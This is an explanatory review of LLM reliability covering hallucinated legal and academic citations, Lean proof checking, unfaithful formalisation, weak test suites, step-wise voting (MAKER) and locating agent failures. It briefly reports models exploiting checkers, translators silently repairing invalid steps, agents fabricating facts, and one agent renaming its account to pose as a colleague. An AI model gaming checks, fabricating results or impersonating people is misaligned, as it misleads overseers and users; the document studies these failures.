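Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated citation. A citation that gives a real paper the wrong conference name could be classed as a hallucination or an ordinary mistake, and that choice changes which checker ranks first. Web links are similarly hard to classify. Rao and colleagues (2026), cited by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, use a benchmark for research agents to distinguish invented links from real ones that no longer work.

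These errors affect authors because a flag amounts to an accusation. ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations but also reported that its automatic checker had a significant false positive rate.

### Invented citations in court

Retrieval has not made specialised legal tools fully reliable. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their 2025 study describes older products. HalluHard took about 200 of its 250 legal questions from that study, but its hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with search (35.6% and 33.0%) are not directly comparable with the Stanford figures, because these are general-purpose models and HalluHard scored individual claims.

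Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on content hallucinated by AI, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had roughly tripled by 10 October 2026, when the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

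More lawyers and litigants may be using AI, and courts may be looking harder for mistakes, so this growth does not show that the tools are getting worse. The database also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out filings in which AI made no mistake or nobody noticed one.

*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an undated analysis of 342 cases from the database, found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. On HalluHard's research questions, however, models with search were several times as likely to cite a real source that did not support the claim as to give a wrong reference. One possible explanation is that many of the people in the court cases used chatbots without search. Invented cases are also easier to catch, because an opponent only has to look up the citation. To show that a real case was misrepresented, the opponent has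 to read it.

Courts have begun to make people who file documents responsible for checking their citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

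## How much do code execution and proof checkers help?

Code execution and proof checkers help a lot on tasks where a computer can compute or check the answer exactly. In one 2026 experiment, frontier models went from almost no right answers to almost all when code was run. A proof checker can guarantee that a theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. Neither tool protects against a mistake in what the computer is asked to do, such as a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem or a test suite that misses a bug.

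### A task with no shortcuts

The tool in the "deterministic horizon" study was a finished solver. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) instead tested models that had to write their own programs. The task was to reconstruct a Boolean circuit, which turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1.

The circuit is a list of terms. Each term combines one switch with three data bits, and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first terms in the list and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and must work out which three data bits belong to the next term. The number of terms it receives is the depth. With 12 data bits there are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

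A smaller version has four data bits, v₁ to v₄, and two data bits per term. The known terms are a₁v₁v₂ and a₂v₂v₃, where a₁ and a₂ are switches. The hidden term's switch is on in every example.

| Example | a₁ a₂ | v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ | Output | Known terms contribute | Hidden term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
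| 4 | 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In example 1, the first known term is 1 and the output is 0, so the hidden term must also be 1, because two 1s cancel out. The hidden term equals 1 in examples 1 and 2, and the only data bits that are 1 in both are v₁ and v₄, so the answer is v₁v₄. A model that ignored the known terms and looked for a pair that matches the outputs directly would find v₃v₄, which matches all four outputs but is wrong.

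Each added term therefore adds work that the model cannot skip. About half the switches are on in a typical example, so at depth 255 each output mixes in about 128 known terms, and one mistake can flip the result. Working through all 32 examples takes about 4,000 small calculations. Koplow and colleagues also chose the data so that each term equals 1 about half the time. An output with two earlier terms switched on matches the hidden term only about 50.4% of the time, which is little help to a solver that does not know those earlier terms.

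The earlier terms don't help predict the next one either, because the researchers drew them all at random. Their mathematical guarantee covers only one example at a time, so a solver might still find a pattern across several. They tested this with simulated solvers that lacked some of the information, and none could do the task at depth 31 or beyond. A short program with all the information can solve it quickly at any depth.

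### Results with and without code

Koplow and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort:

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

The prompt contained everything the models needed, so missing knowledge cannot explain the collapse. Sol's result at depth 255 leaves out four runs that ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers the result to 88%, still far above 1%. The researchers tested no depths between 15 and 127, so the collapse could begin anywhere in that range.

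They also tested four small Qwen3 models, two of them reasoning models. Without tools, even the best fell close to chance by depth 31. When the models could run Python for up to ten rounds, the reasoning models stayed accurate, while the direct-answering models improved but still became less accurate with depth. At depth 127, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model often needed to run its program only once, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running the program, seeing the result and fixing the code. At depth 31, using code raised average token use by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens than without code.

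### What caused the gain

Besides doing the arithmetic, a code tool gives a model extra rounds in which to reconsider, and writing a program might help it find the right method. Koplow and colleagues separated these effects by taking the tool away. After a small reasoning model had solved a step at depth 31 with code, they kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code. It then had to find the next term from new examples, with up to three revisions.

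Both models scored near chance. In 500 trials, the smaller one went from 0.2% on its first attempt to 0% after revising, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%. A correct method and time to reflect barely helped the models without a way to carry out the method. This fits the earlier finding that models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the algorithm.

The ablation used depth 32, where the calculation was far beyond what these models could do alone, so knowing the method had little chance to help. It might have helped at a shallower depth, where they sometimes succeed. The researchers also did not repeat the ablation on the frontier models.

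How far the main result generalises is less clear. Koplow and colleagues point out that a large enough circuit of this kind can represent any computable function, but that does not mean models will fail on other tasks in the same way. The experiment suits code unusually well because the prompt contains all the facts and a fast, exact method exists. "Depth" here also measures the amount of exact bookkeeping more than the length of an argument, since the known terms do not depend on one another.

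Each score also measures a single step, with all earlier terms given correctly. If a model got each of 255 steps right 98% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, its chance of reconstructing all 255 terms would be 0.98²⁵⁵, or about 0.6%.

### Propose, test, revise

In the circuit experiment, code calculated the answer, but nothing checked whether the program used the right method. Code can also test an answer and send it back to the model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general description of this loop.

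In their design, the model receives a problem and proposes a plan. For a puzzle about stacking blocks, a program called VAL simulates the plan, using a list of what each action requires and what it changes. If the plan picks up a block that has another on top, VAL rejects it. The feedback can be "try again", one error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested fix. Software combines the feedback from all the checkers into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan. The system outputs a plan only when every exact checker accepts it.

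Any plan that comes out is therefore correct according to the rules in the checker. But the loop may never produce a plan, because that depends on the model eventually proposing a good one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one correct plan in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 24%, ten attempts give a 94% chance. With p at 0.1%, they give only 1%.

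With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, accuracy on the block puzzles rose to 82%, while none of six models that Kambhampati and colleagues tested without a checker exceeded 59%. When the actions and objects were renamed, leaving the logic unchanged, this feedback loop reached only about 10%, because the models rarely proposed a plausible plan. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7% with the best earlier prompting methods. The loop improved this about sixfold, but the score was still low.

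Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. Reasoning models soon weakened the claim about planning, and the trained proof graders described earlier weaken the claim about checking. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview alone solved 97.8% of the standard block puzzles but only 23.6% of 110 harder ones, which take at least 20 steps. With an external checker, it solved 98.2% of the harder puzzles.

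Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the standard puzzles in about a tenth of a second each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview. Where such a solver exists, it is usually the better choice. The loop is more useful when no ready-made solver exists but a program can still check the answers.

o1-preview also struggles with problems that have no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the block puzzles impossible, it recognised only 27 of them as such. For 54 others it produced a full plan, which had to be wrong. A checker would reject all of these plans, but no number of rejections shows that a valid plan doesn't exist.

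### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers apply the same loop to mathematics and to claims about software. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or model writes a theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's programming language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted.

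The kernel rules out the premise smuggling described earlier because it does not accept "by a standard argument" as a step. An author can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but anyone can search the code for that word. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models: "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

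The drawback is that every detail needs a proof. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from the theory of randomised algorithms. One step of the proof combines several quick calculations using only simple operations on bits. Human readers accept at once that the combined calculation is also quick, but proving it in Lean for a formal model of a computer is very complicated. Another step fails for short inputs, which an author can ignore in a paper but has to handle in Lean.

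The guarantee also assumes that Lean itself works. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug, since fixed, that let Lean display a bogus short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Kleppmann was too optimistic when he called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker, but a rare software bug is still a much smaller risk than trusting a model to judge its own proof.

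### Machine-checked results in 2026

Models can now write very long proofs that pass a proof checker. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean version in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that this version uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long, so a person could not realistically check it by reading.

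Models have also proved new theorems this way. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a restricted form of the Boolean satisfiability problem described earlier. It held that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, ignoring constants in the exponent, as

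2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

For large enough n, this grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c, however small. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so although the theorem is true, the algorithm has no practical use in this form.

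In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, again with Lean versions, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants can be computed quickly, but the new proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any polynomial as the grid gets larger. Researchers had been trying to settle this since the late 1970s.

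The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

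Each of these proofs covers a specific security property. For one library, the property is that single-threaded test programs built from it never crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. This is stronger than testing because it covers every such input, not just a sample. It does not establish that the programs produce the right output or are safe on larger inputs.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

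When Lean accepts a proof, the remaining question is what the proof is about. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that the kernel does not check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem in ordinary language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum:

| Lean version, in words | Result |
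|---|---|
| If the set is not empty, some point x has a value at least as high as every other point's | The intended theorem |
| The same, but without the condition that the set is not empty | False, because an empty set has no points |
| For every point y, some point x has a value at least as high | True but trivial, because x can be y itself |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Someone would eventually notice the missing condition, because the version without it is false and can't be proved. The trivial version is more dangerous because Lean would accept its proof.

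A human expert can often spot such a mistake by reading the statement, but this gets harder when the statement depends on many definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the proof's main statement means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false.

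Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the Xena post's author had no reason to expect errors. But readers who see "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

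Translation matters most when the aim is to check a model's reasoning. A system can translate each step of a reasoning trace into Lean and have a prover search for a proof. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such translations preserve mistakes in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as correct and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. A faithful translation of an altered step should be false, so if the prover could prove the translation, the translator had silently corrected the error.

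In one case, a step that began with 3ˣ = 5 and led to 45 was altered to lead to 51. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, made the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the translators to produce provable statements. A silent correction may be harmless for someone who wants a theorem proved, but it defeats the purpose of a check, because Lean then accepts the repaired step while the faulty one stays in the trace. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made fewer silent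 corrections than the specialised ones.

Cornish and colleagues combine the failures into a minimum rate of unfaithful translation:

minimum rate = ½ × (valid steps refuted) + ½ × (altered steps proved) + (steps with no usable translation)

A translator with rates of 4%, 40% and 6% would have a minimum rate of 2 + 20 + 6 = 28%, which hides how badly it does on the invalid steps that a checker is meant to catch. Goedel had the lowest overall rate of the specialised translators for a similar reason, despite its silent corrections.

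The true rate could be higher than this minimum because the prover may fail to settle a statement and some bad translations pass unnoticed. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs, and tests check only the cases that someone thought of. Suppose a program should find the median of a list, but every test uses a list with an odd number of items. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle item will pass, even if it gives wrong answers for lists with an even number.

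Incomplete tests once inflated the scores of coding models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a method for generating extra tests, and used it to give the HumanEval benchmark about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because the original tests had accepted programs that failed the new ones.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In a loop that relies on such a test, the model will keep revising correct code until it stops trying or breaks the code.

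Accepting wrong programs becomes a bigger problem when a model can keep trying until something passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept. If the tests accept every right attempt and the attempts are independent, then

selective risk = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

For tests that accept 1% of wrong programs, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
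|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 67% |

The same tests are reliable on easy problems and misleading on hard ones. A proof checker's f is close to zero, so models can use one to search for proofs of open problems, where almost every attempt fails. The calculation also assumes that the model is not trying to exploit gaps in the tests. Models sometimes learn to exploit a checker, as a later section discusses.

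### Tasks with no exact checker

Running code or checking a proof cannot settle many questions, such as whether an essay is persuasive, a forecast is sound or a historical explanation is right. Yu and colleagues note that using a model for consequential claims requires both a way to check them and a policy for when to answer, verify, revise or decline.

Even an exact checker may cover only part of the task. In the travel-planning experiment, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote programs to check the user's budget and other firm limits, as well as common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. A program can count different attractions, but it can't determine whether the traveller will enjoy them. The LLM-Modulo design allows language models to act as critics on style and preference, with no guarantee that they are right. A plan that passes every check might therefore be affordable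 and free of scheduling conflicts but still not suit the traveller.

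## Can splitting a task into small steps and checking each one prevent failure?

Splitting works very well when someone can divide the task in advance into steps that a model usually gets right, and when the model's mistakes vary between attempts. Under these conditions, one system made more than a million correct moves in a row. Few long tasks can be divided this way. For the rest, a protocol has to detect that a run has gone wrong and return to an earlier point, and models often identify that point incorrectly.

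### One call per move

When Apple's researchers asked models for the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disk puzzle with a system called MAKER, which calls the model separately for every move:

1. Software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history.
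2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. If the reply is too long or has the wrong format, the software discards it and asks again.
4. Each remaining reply counts as a vote. The software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the next call.

With k = 3, for example, A wins after the votes A, A, B, A, A because it is three votes ahead. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

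Each call starts afresh, so the model never sees its earlier reasoning mistakes, which removes one source of self-conditioning. But if a wrong position wins a vote, every later call builds on it, with no record that could expose the error.

### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and suppose that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the rival k ahead. The sequence won by the right answer is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. Therefore

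probability that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

A 20-disk puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and every vote has to come out right. If p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. A run then averages about 1.08 errors, and the chance of a run with no errors is 34%. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a run with no errors rises to 99%.

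| Lead required (k) | Each vote 90% right | Each vote 99% right | Each vote 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | Almost 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If each vote is correct with probability p and an answer must lead by k votes to be accepted, a step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes on average. At 99% accuracy, raising k from 3 to 4 therefore adds about a third to the number of calls. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

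Larger steps would cost far more because long replies rarely match exactly. If each call covered m moves, the whole reply would be correct with probability pᵐ, and the expected cost at the same k would be 1 ÷ pᵐ⁻¹ times as high. At 99% accuracy per move (p = 0.99), the cost would be about 2.7 times as high for 100 moves per call and 23,000 times as high for 1,000.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that votes are independent and that there is only one rival answer. The last assumption is cautious, since wrong votes are less likely to win when they are split among several answers. Assuming independence is riskier, because a particular position might lead the model to make the same mistake repeatedly.

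### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a direct-answering model, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, though the reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors. For a 95% chance of success, the formula required k = 3. The software discarded replies longer than 750 tokens.

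The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It made at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They report one complete run, so we don't know how often the system would succeed.

The errors were not fully independent. In an early test of two passes over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got a step wrong both times, but it made so few mistakes that the test could easily have missed a rare difficult step. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding malformed replies instead of repairing them reduced the number of such steps. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter replies.

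The hardest step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the top of a peg. In the wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies added disk 13 to one end of the list and some to the other, which split the wrong votes between two answers. A program that checked moves against the rules could have rejected both answers immediately, but MAKER's software checked only the format and whether every disk appeared exactly once.

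### A known plan

The strategy in the prompt is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. A short program could use this strategy to solve the puzzle without a language model.

Meyerson and colleagues reply that their aim was to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long task, not to solve the puzzle. A puzzle that allows no mistakes exposes errors that one that tolerates mistakes would hide. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method, because its steps were already defined, each step has one right answer, and a short prompt contains everything the model needs. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of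 a known plan" and leaves planning to future work.

As with voting on whole answers, more votes make the result worse when the most common answer is wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single rival, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. One such step in a million is enough to ruin the run, and it would hardly affect the average accuracy the researchers measured beforehand. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Either might help, but judges from different companies have made the same errors, so using different models does not guarantee independent votes.

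In a more general version of MAKER, the model decides how to divide the problem instead of following a supplied plan. It proposes several ways to split a task in two, votes on them, solves the parts and votes on how to combine the results. With enough votes, this system correctly solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication tested and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, multiplication has exact answers and a well-known method. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may have no suitable division, or none that is practical to find.

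### Checks that connect the steps

MAKER votes on each step separately. In a proof or a program, the parts constrain one another, so checking several together can reveal which one is wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse systems with such checks using the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover lost data from the data that arrived. They contrast these systems with ones where every agent answers the same question, for which plain voting is enough if the agents' errors are independent and each agent does better than chance.

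One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). Suppose separate checkers have confirmed steps 1 and 2, but the checker for step 3 timed out. If another check of steps 1 to 3 together fails, step 3 must be the faulty one. If that check had passed, it would have confirmed all three steps.

Now suppose the checkers for steps 2 and 3 both timed out. The failed joint check shows that at least one of these steps is wrong, but not which. Exchanging the same results again cannot identify the wrong step, so the system needs another check that covers only one of the two. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call an unresolved group like this a stopping set. Their theory predicts what share of claims will remain unresolved in a large network and shows where extra checks would break up small stopping sets.

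The theory assumes that a checker may fail to return a verdict but never returns a false one. This fits a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time, but not a model that confidently approves a false step. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that the theory does not cover such errors or correlated failures.

### Finding the first mistake

An agent fixing a bug or researching a question chooses its next step from what it has just found, so nobody can list the steps in advance. A protocol can still look for the first mistake once the run is over. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run and, except in the science runs, labelled every step as right or wrong.

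Mistakes tended to follow mistakes:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but hard tasks could too, because they contain more wrong steps throughout. After a first mistake, agents solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since programming agents can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. Within each field, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether agents solved the task.

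Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best success rate for each type of run was 26.8% in software engineering, 32.3% in computer use, and 63.2% in science, where the runs were much shorter.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the human labels. It located mistakes better than the larger models, and they used it to choose among several complete runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer-use tasks, the runs it selected succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the runs it selected succeeded 78.0% of the time, only slightly more than a single run by the best agent (76.8%).

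These gains come from picking a good run rather than repairing a bad one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that an agent could back out when Scout flags an error, but they did not test this. Backing out would also be hard in the roughly 43% of failed runs where the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

### Starting over

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether a labelled mistake is a useful place to intervene. They took 47 failed runs by a programming agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, restored the exact state after many of the steps, and had the agent continue repeatedly from each state. The share of continuations that succeeded indicates how likely the run still was to succeed from that point. In one run, the number of successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after the agent ran a search that led it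 to the wrong part of the code.

Four leading models also read the runs and tried to identify the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they chose, the agent's chance of success did not fall. They chose the step with the largest fall in only 7 of 188 answers. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so there was no single turning point.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the agent abandoned a run and started the task again with its remaining steps:

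| When the agent starts over | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| When a fresh start is measurably better than continuing | 57% |
| At the largest measured fall | 56% |
| After step 10 in every run | 37% |
| At the mistake a model identifies | 36% to 41% |

Restarting at the steps the models chose did harm, partly because the newest models also found "mistakes" in 8 of 10 successful runs. Real restarts at 30 of the measured points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding these points took about 331 continuations per failed run, so for now the method is useful mainly for research. The estimates for measured restarts also assume that the agent never abandons a run that would have succeeded.

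### Returning to the mistake and correcting it

Another option is to restore an earlier state, replace one action and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tried this in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They chose 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. For each one, a second model read the whole run, was told that the run had failed, and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement action. As a control, it also continued five times after repeating its original action.

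The control, which restored a random step and repeated the original action without any diagnosis, succeeded 27.7% of the time. The 13 models raised the success rate over this control by between 32.3 percentage points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 51.3 points (Grok 4.7), but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

In one failed run, an agent paid a customer compensation but sent an inadequate email. Nine of the models proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Another model changed the amount of a refund, and all five attempts failed, whereas three of five had succeeded in the control.

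These results look much better than those of Shen and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different things. In the shop experiment, the second model supplied a correction, while a fresh start gives the agent no new information. A correction can also work at a step other than the one where the original mistake occurred.

Preventing a failure during a run can be harder than explaining it afterwards. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs and intervene at most once before an irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions improved the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two tasks.

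### What a checkpoint cannot restore

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. In the simulated shop, the software can undo a refund by restoring the whole shop to a checkpoint. An agent working with real services may restore its own memory and files without recovering the refunded money.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not change the account name back.

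To find out how errors enter such runs, Wang and colleagues had the model Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of these errors, and fabricated facts, results or inputs for 26%.

In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents typically responded to a detected problem with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. No response fully removed the error in any of the 95 runs.

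The annotations also list which controls could have observed an error and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

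These are untested judgements about what each control could have reached. A judge can have all the evidence and still miss the error, as the low scores for finding the first mistake show.

A checkpoint does not detect errors by itself, so something else has to find them. If that had happened, restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have run into it again.

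The annotations are uncertain because no human checked a sample of them. In 52 of 88 runs that already had human labels, the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the human's choice. The two can legitimately differ because a false belief may enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues also found some failures that no agent had caused. In 25 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced.

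### When to discard history

Discarding history helps when what remains is enough for the next step. MAKER can drop almost all of the history because the prompt contains the full position and the previous move. The previous move is needed because the strategy depends on whether the smallest disk has just moved.

A fresh start can help an agent that has adopted a wrong diagnosis, but it also throws away useful work. Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest a simple rule, which is to start over only if

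chance of success from a fresh start with the remaining steps > chance of success from continuing

Suppose an agent has used 30 of its 100 steps, and a fresh start would succeed 45% of the time in the remaining 70. The agent should start over if continuing would succeed 20% of the time, but not if continuing would succeed 60% of the time. In practice, it is difficult to estimate these chances without much computation.

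Agents that shorten their history may also lose the evidence that would correct them. In 32 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error was already present when the error first appeared. Removing old messages could have removed that evidence and left the false belief in the plan. Similarly, models in Mittal's experiments did worse with a shortened history and a summary of the current state.

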